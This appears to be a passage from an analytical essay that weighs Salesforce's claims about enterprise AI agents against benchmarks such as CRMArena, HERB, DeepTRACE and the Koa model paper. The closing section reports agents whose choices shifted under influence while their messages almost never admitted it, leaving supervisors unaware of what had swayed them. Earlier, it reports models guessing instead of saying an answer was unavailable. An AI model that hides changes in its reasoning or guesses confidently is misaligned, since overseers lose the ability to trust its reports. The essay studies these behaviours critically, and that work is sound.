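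Salesforce used these results to make a case for Agentforce, its agent platform. In *Why Generic LLM Agents Fall Short in Enterprise Environments*, Salesforce pointed out that the tests used generic agents without context from a business's data and metadata (information about how its records are organised). Savarese wrote that Agentforce "is built differently". That may be so, but neither paper's results include a score for it. The agents in the tests could also search company records and help articles, so they had some grounding, but they still often failed.

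An outside team has since provided better evidence for Savarese's method. He recommended a cycle of "synthesize, measure, and train", which means inventing realistic business data, testing agents on it and using the results to train them. In *CRMWeaver*, Lai, Yang and colleagues (2025) did much the same at Alibaba and Southeast University. They trained a Chinese open model with only 4 billion parameters on examples built from CRMArena's data and tested it on CRMArena-Pro's single-message tasks.

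| Model | Selling to businesses | Selling to consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Small model before training | 19.9% | 20.3% |
| Small model after training, with stored guidelines | 55.6% | 57.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.1% | 58.3% |
| Kimi-K2, a large open model | 54.3% | 55.8% |

This also supports his earlier case for small, specialised models. A larger model wrote the stored guidelines, but they added less than two points. The result still calls for caution because CRMArena-Pro extends CRMArena, so the training had covered similar tasks. Most of the advantage also came from database questions. On checking company policy, the small model scored 27 and 31 percent, compared with Gemini's 41 and 42.

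All of these scores are for models from 2025 or earlier. In July 2026 Salesforce's *CRMArena Leaderboard* still ranked o1 first and listed no 2026 models. The addition of o1 alone had raised the best score by almost ten points, from GPT-4o's 54.4 percent. Current models would probably do much better, so 35 percent is not a reliable estimate of what a business would get today.

### Finding the right records

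*Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data* (Choubey, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced HERB, a test for examining more closely why grounded systems fail. It also comes from Salesforce's laboratory, but Savarese isn't an author. The test uses an invented software company with 530 employees and 39,190 records, mostly chat messages but also documents, meeting transcripts and code changes. Answering a question usually means combining several of these. To find who reviewed a product plan, for example, a system has to locate the plan, find comments in chats and meetings, and match the speakers' names to employee numbers.

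The best system scored 32.96 out of 100. To find out whether search or reasoning was to blame, the researchers gave the models progressively more help:

| What the model had to work with | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Search across the whole company | 25.4 | 33.0 |
| Search within one product's records | 41.9 | 43.4 |
| All of that product's records, no search needed | 76.6 | 38.8 |
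| Only the records containing the answer | 85.8 | 61.7 |

Choubey and colleagues called retrieval the main bottleneck, which was true for Gemini. Its score rose by 35 points when it no longer had to search within a product's records, and by another 9 when the researchers removed the irrelevant ones. It lost the remaining 14 points mostly to faulty reasoning or to overlooking part of the evidence. GPT-4o, however, did slightly worse when given all the product's records than when it searched them, and it lost 38 points even when given exactly the right ones. Better search would help a company using Gemini far more than one using GPT-4o.

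The agents also searched poorly. In a sample of 50 questions, GPT-4o often relied on the first results it found, and in 21 cases it never used the tools for looking up employees, customers or code changes.

HERB includes 699 questions that the records can't answer. When searching the whole company's records, Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised about 64 percent of them as unanswerable, GPT-4o 23 percent and o4-mini only 6 percent. So o4-mini, which had often guessed on SimpleQA, also guessed when its search found nothing useful, as Kalai and colleagues had warned such models would.

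### Whether citations support the answer

Since 2023, Savarese had wanted AI output to cite its sources. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether the citations in public AI search tools could be trusted. Savarese wasn't one of the six authors, five of whom worked at Salesforce and one at Microsoft.

They put 303 questions to nine systems, including "deep research" tools that search the web at length and write a report. Software split each answer into separate statements and recorded which sources each one cited. GPT-5 then judged, for every statement and every source, whether the source supported the statement. Citation accuracy is the share of citations whose source supports the statement. In the paper's worked example, four of an answer's seven citations are right, so its citation accuracy is 57 percent.

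| System, August 2025 | Citation accuracy | Relevant statements with no support in any listed source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 web search | 31.4% | 58.9% |

Even in the best system, about one citation in five pointed to a source that didn't support the statement. Listing more sources didn't help much. YouChat listed an average of 57 per answer but didn't cite two thirds of them.

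The highest numbers in the last column are hard to believe. Almost none of Perplexity's relevant statements had any support, which is odd if 58 percent of its citations were right. Most of the correct citations would have to be attached to sentences that the researchers classed as irrelevant, such as introductions. The paper also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3 percent in one place and 40.3 percent in another. GPT-5's judgements agreed only moderately with human checkers' judgements, with a correlation of 0.62 on 100 examples. The general finding that a citation often fails to support its claim is more reliable than any single percentage.

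These tools search the open web, so a company's agent that searches a small, tidy collection of documents might cite more accurately. But an answer that linked to the expired refund page could still get a perfect score for citation accuracy, as it could for faithfulness.

### Results from customers

Salesforce's main example of success was 1-800Accountant, an American accounting firm for small businesses. Salesforce wrote that Agentforce, drawing on the firm's guides and the US tax authority's website, "autonomously resolved 70% of chat engagements" during the 2025 tax season. A chat counted as resolved if the customer didn't then need an appointment, a support case or a call.

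That is good evidence that the agent saved staff time, but it doesn't measure whether the answers were correct. If a customer believes a wrong answer about a deduction, she has no reason to call, so the chat counts as resolved. The mistake may surface months later, when the tax authority writes to her. Some of the other customers may have given up. To measure accuracy, the firm would need accountants to check the answers in a random sample of resolved chats, and Salesforce reported no such check.

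Itai Asseo, a senior director at Salesforce's AI research group, told VentureBeat that its technology had been "twice as much" accurate in customer trials as major competitors' products. This claim is even harder to assess than the other one about customers, because he gave no percentages. It could mean 90 percent accuracy against 45, or 40 against 20.

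## 2026: Salesforce's Koa model, and how the claim about scale stands now

Salesforce announced Koa, its first reasoning model for CRM work, on 15 September 2026 at its annual conference, Dreamforce. It designed Koa for jobs such as qualifying a sales lead or sending a customer's complaint to the right team, which require the model to choose and use software tools. Salesforce lists an article by Savarese called *Why We Post-Trained Our Own Reasoning Model*, and he co-wrote the technical paper, *Salesforce Koa* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026). The paper is a useful test of his view that specialisation can matter more than size, because it gives scores for the same model before and after Salesforce specialised it.

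### A specialised model, but not a small one

Salesforce built Koa from Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model that Nvidia lets others run and adapt. It is about 17 times the size of the models Savarese cited in his case for small models. Nvidia had already post-trained it, so Salesforce was specialising a capable general model. Koa is therefore evidence for specialising models, but hardly any evidence for using small ones.

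His argument about cost holds up better. Nemotron 3 Super is a mixture-of-experts model, and VentureBeat's figures imply that it uses about 12 billion parameters per token, so running it should take less than twice the arithmetic of an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters. Salesforce also compressed Koa by storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16, which halves the memory it needs to about 120 gigabytes.

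Chen and colleagues write that businesses often need more control over deployment, customisation, governance and cost than an outside provider allows. These reasons for owning a model apply whatever its size. Savarese had also wanted companies to be able to inspect the training data, but Salesforce chose only the data it added to Nvidia's model.

Agentforce also uses a smaller model for a narrower job, which is to work out what each customer wants and where to send the request. Salesforce used to give this job to a general model, which was slow and expensive. It replaced that model with a classifier fine-tuned from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which has about 20 billion parameters. Sorting requests into known categories is much closer to the kind of task Savarese had in mind in 2024.

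### How Salesforce trained Koa

Rohan Kumar, Salesforce's chief platform and engineering officer, said at the launch that the company had combined supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Salesforce debuts Koa, a specialized model built to reason about CRM data*. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect examples of good replies and adjust the model's parameters to make those replies more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

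According to the October version of the paper, however, the finished Koa had no supervised stage. The researchers had tried supervised fine-tuning in a preliminary study. It slightly lowered the base model's score on multi-turn tool use, from 54.1 to 53.3 percent, while reinforcement learning raised it to 59.5. But the supervised version did better on Salesforce's own single-turn CRM test, and the researchers had trained it with cautious settings, so it might have scored higher with different ones.

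The reinforcement learning works like this:

1. Describing the agent. An author writes a specification in Agent Script, Salesforce's language for configuring agents. It sets out where each kind of request goes, which tools are available there and what instructions apply.
2. Inventing customers. Software expands the specification into many situations and personalities, each with a numbered list of things the customer wants.
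3. Playing out the conversation. A smaller Nvidia model, with about 30 billion parameters, plays the customer. It also makes up the tools' output when there is no real system behind them.
4. Scoring. The smaller model reads the transcript and marks each item on the list as resolved or not. Koa's reward is the share it resolved, or zero if it made the same tool call twice in a row.
5. Comparing attempts. Koa tries the same conversation several times, and the system compares each attempt with the others.

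The comparison gives the method its name, group relative policy optimisation. Each attempt gets an "advantage":

advantage = (its reward − the average reward of the other attempts) ÷ the spread of the others' rewards

Suppose the shopper with the coat wants to know whether she can still get a refund and also wants to change her address. Koa makes four attempts: one resolves both requests, two resolve one each, and one resolves neither, for rewards of 1, ½, ½ and 0. Each attempt is compared with the average of the other three. For the best attempt that average is ⅓, so it is ⅔ ahead. The worst is ⅔ behind, and the middle two equal the average. Training then makes the words and tool calls of the best attempt more likely and those of the worst less likely. If all four had earned the same reward, they would have provided no training signal and the system would have discarded them.

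The scoring step builds Savarese's 2023 remedy into the training. When a question depends on the customer's or the company's data, the judge may mark it as resolved only if the answer is based on a successful tool call, so Koa should get no credit for guessing a refund period. But Koa could still get full marks for looking up the expired policy and telling the shopper she had 60 days.

Salesforce says that the invented scenarios covered more than 14 industries and that it used no customer data. Chen and colleagues describe a first stage of training in settings that included healthcare administration and estate agency, then a second on specifications from Salesforce's own working agents. They also say that all the training data was public or synthetic. But for the compression step they used calibration data "drawn from the production distribution", and they do not say whether any of it came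 from customers.

### The claim of three times fewer errors

Salesforce said at the launch that Koa matched or beat leading models on CRM tasks, with three times fewer errors. Nordqvist (2026), in *Salesforce launches Koa, a CRM reasoning model built on Nvidia’s Nemotron*, identified the test as CRM Bench, which is Salesforce's own. Its tasks include updating a sales opportunity, routing a case and scheduling a follow-up. His report doesn't name the rival models or define an error, and the scores in the October paper don't show a threefold difference:

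| CRM Bench | Identifying the topic | Function calls | Written answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, before Salesforce's training | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Koa | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

If any shortfall from a perfect score counts as error, Koa's error rate is 13 percent, compared with 19 percent for GPT-4.1 and 10 percent for GPT-5.5. Koa would have needed a score of about 0.94 to make a third as many errors as GPT-4.1. It beat GPT-5.5 on function calls, but only by 15 percent errors to 18. Goldstuck (2026), in *Salesforce packs 27 years of CRM know-how into Koa*, compared the launch claim with the paper's first version and found that Koa scored 0.86 overall, just behind Claude Opus 4.8 at 0.87.

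Another test in the paper is more relevant to the claim. On a set of human-labelled tool calls, Koa had a "non-hallucination rate" of 98.9 percent, the highest of any model. Its failure rate was 1.1 percent, compared with 2.6 percent for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 percent for GPT-5.5. But "hallucination" here means only calling a tool outside the permitted list, so the rate does not cover false statements to customers, such as a wrong refund period.

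The column for written answers matters more for hallucination in the ordinary sense, and there Koa scored 0.78, down from 0.85 for the model it came from. Salesforce's training improved the model's actions but seems to have made its written answers worse. A company whose customers mostly ask questions might be better off with the original model.

Koa also became worse at recognising when not to use its tools. One part of the Berkeley function-calling test offers the model tools that don't fit the request, so the right response is to call none of them. Nemotron 3 Super did this 71.7 percent of the time, Koa 63.8 percent and GPT-5.5 85.4 percent. Almost all of the drop came in the second stage of training, on Salesforce's own workflows. Kalai and colleagues had argued that models learn to guess when scoring never rewards "I don't know", and rewarding a model for resolving requests through tools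 may similarly lead it to call tools when it shouldn't. Chen and colleagues describe a training exercise that could help, in which the software withholds a tool the agent needs and gives no reward if the agent changes a record too early.

### How much the specialised training added

Salesforce's most demanding test, CRMAgentBench, has 97 tasks, each a full conversation in which the agent must take the right actions and avoid forbidden ones. Koa completed 87 percent of them. Nemotron 3 Super scored 79 percent before the extra training that produced Koa, GPT-4.1 scored 82 percent, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each scored 91 percent. Koa also tied with Nvidia's Nemotron Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters. The tie is probably the paper's best result for Savarese's position, since specialisation made up for a more than fourfold difference in size.

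The test had so few tasks, though, that Koa succeeded in only about seven more conversations than the model it started from. Its customer service score stayed at 77 percent, while GPT-5.5 scored 92 percent.

The researchers also tried to isolate the effect of training on Salesforce's own workflows. On human-labelled tool calls, this stage raised the share that Koa got completely right from 82.5 to 84.2 percent. Compressing the model then raised its accuracy at naming the right tool from 94.8 to 96.6 percent. Compression adds no knowledge, so this gain may be mostly noise. The gain from the specialised stage was no bigger, so it may be mostly noise too. On a second set of calls, which other models had generated and graded, Koa scored 84.7 percent, practically the same as before any of Salesforce's training, and GPT-5.5 scored 90.2 percent.

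GPT-5.5's breadth as a general model can be an advantage outside Salesforce's own tasks. On Tau2Bench, a public test of customer service, Koa narrowly beat GPT-5.5 in retail, by 83.3 percent to 81.6, but scored 59.2 percent in telecoms to GPT-5.5's 95.8. On these results, a retailer could reasonably choose Koa and a phone company could reasonably choose GPT-5.5.

When Salesforce launched Koa, it was already using the model internally and starting pilots with six customers, including Formula 1, Xero and 1-800Accountant, the firm behind the 70 percent figure for resolved chats. It planned to make Koa generally available in the United States in winter 2026, with an open beta shortly afterwards.

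### Business data that isn't text

In Salesforce's *Operational Intelligence*, Savarese argues more broadly that a business runs on records, transactions and measurements that change over time, and that a model trained on text has "fluency without understanding" of them. His example is Engineering360, an internal Salesforce system that brought together 90 billion records about the work of 15,000 engineers. Even then, the most important questions took days to answer.

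He describes two remedies from his laboratory. Deep Insights analyses tables of records, looks for the cause of a change and recommends what to do about it. Moirai is a family of models that are trained on sequences of numbers and forecast things like how many calls a contact centre will get. They can also account for context, such as a holiday weekend or a product launch.

This extends his 2023 description of language models as masters "only" of language, and it overstates the case similarly. He says a model trained on text can't read numbers that change over time, because nobody taught it to treat a number as a quantity. But a language model doesn't have to do the arithmetic if it can call other software to do it. In CRMArena, o1 almost always found the most common product fault when it had suitable functions to call. A forecasting model may still be much better at forecasting, but Savarese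 gives no accuracy figures for either system, and his supporting quotes come from Salesforce executives.

The two systems also carry different risks. A contact centre can compare Moirai's forecast with the calls that arrive and learn within days how accurate it was. An explanation of why sales fell is much harder to check, and if Deep Insights gets one wrong, the result could be the "confident failure" Savarese warned about in his first essay.

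### Whether scale still matters

The evidence from 2026 supports Savarese's claim that scale alone doesn't decide how good a model is. VentureBeat reported that Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade 2 beat Nemotron 3 Super in many tests, though it uses 3 billion parameters per token, a quarter as many as Super. It also outperformed an older small model, Nemotron 3 Nano, on nearly every test. Nvidia built Cascade 2 and Nano from the same base, so the improvement over Nano must come from post-training.

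Supplying the right documents isn't always enough either. C3 AI, a business software company, has its own programming system, which doesn't appear in public training data. Lorica (2026) reports in *What I learned from companies training their own models* that models relying on retrieval alone passed 11 percent of the company's coding test. Agents and tools raised leading models to about 60 percent, but each response took about two minutes. Lorica's explanation is that the models had the information but hadn't learned how the system worked. This favours specialised training over grounding alone, at least for unfamiliar technical systems. But when Thomson Reuters tried simple fine-tuning, its models improved on the target tasks and got worse at others, as Koa did.

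Many of the strongest specialised models are now trained from very large ones. In September 2026 the coding company Cognition released SWE-2, trained from Kimi K3, a general model with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), the extra training raised the score on the company's FrontierCode test from 44.2 to 50.0 percent. This was within a point of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, one of the best general models, at 64 percent lower cost. But SWE-2 was far behind on Terminal-Bench 4, where it scored 27.3 percent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8.

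Developers are also using specialised training to build general models. Interconnects AI, a newsletter that the researcher Nathan Lambert founded, describes a common method in 2026 in which developers train a separate expert model for each field and then train one general model to imitate them all. A business that chooses a general model may therefore get one with specialised training, though not in the business's own procedures.

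Post-training itself increasingly requires scale. Lambert (2026) argued in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* that full post-training at the level of the leading models is fast becoming too expensive for most researchers. Salesforce's reinforcement learning for Koa ran on 40 Nvidia B200 chips, which many large companies could afford, but only because Nvidia had already paid for the general model.

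### Fixed rules for agents

Neither size nor specialised training guarantees that an agent will do the same thing every time, so Salesforce takes some decisions away from the model. It piloted Agent Script at Dreamforce 2025 and opened a customer beta that November, according to the website AI Platforms Atlas. A specification limits which tools the model can use at each point in a conversation. In some of Koa's training environments, calling a tool from another part of the workflow returned an error.

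For the coat refund, a company could have ordinary software compare the date of purchase with the refund period and let the agent issue a refund only if the customer qualifies. The model would still interpret her message and write the reply. The software would always make the same decision given the same dates, which removes the kind of inconsistency that makes eight successes in a row unlikely. But if nobody had updated the software's rule from 60 days to 30, it would make the same wrong decision every time.

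Savarese has backed hard limits for at least one kind of agent. On 4 December 2026 he and three colleagues published *When Agents Meet* (Venkit, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an article about agents that bargain with each other. They write that agreeable models "need hard commercial guardrails". In one experiment, agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale, such as price, warranty and delivery date. Sellers got worse deals when they were told what the buyer cared about most, although this should have helped them, and the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13 to 22 percent. A fixed minimum price would at least cap the loss on each sale.

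The article also gives a reason not to wait for better models to solve the problem. When the researchers showed agents misleading images, the more capable models were easier to sway.

In another experiment, they ran 4,400 simulations of agents posting to a shared feed, where one or two agents tried to change the others' minds. The agents admitted to a change of mind in fewer than 0.2 percent of the messages, even when the researchers' probes showed that their choices had shifted. In 2023 Savarese had wanted AI systems to explain how they arrived at their output. A supervisor reading these agents' messages would have learned almost nothing about what had influenced them. Venkit and colleagues advise companies to monitor what information their agents see and check the decisions that follow.
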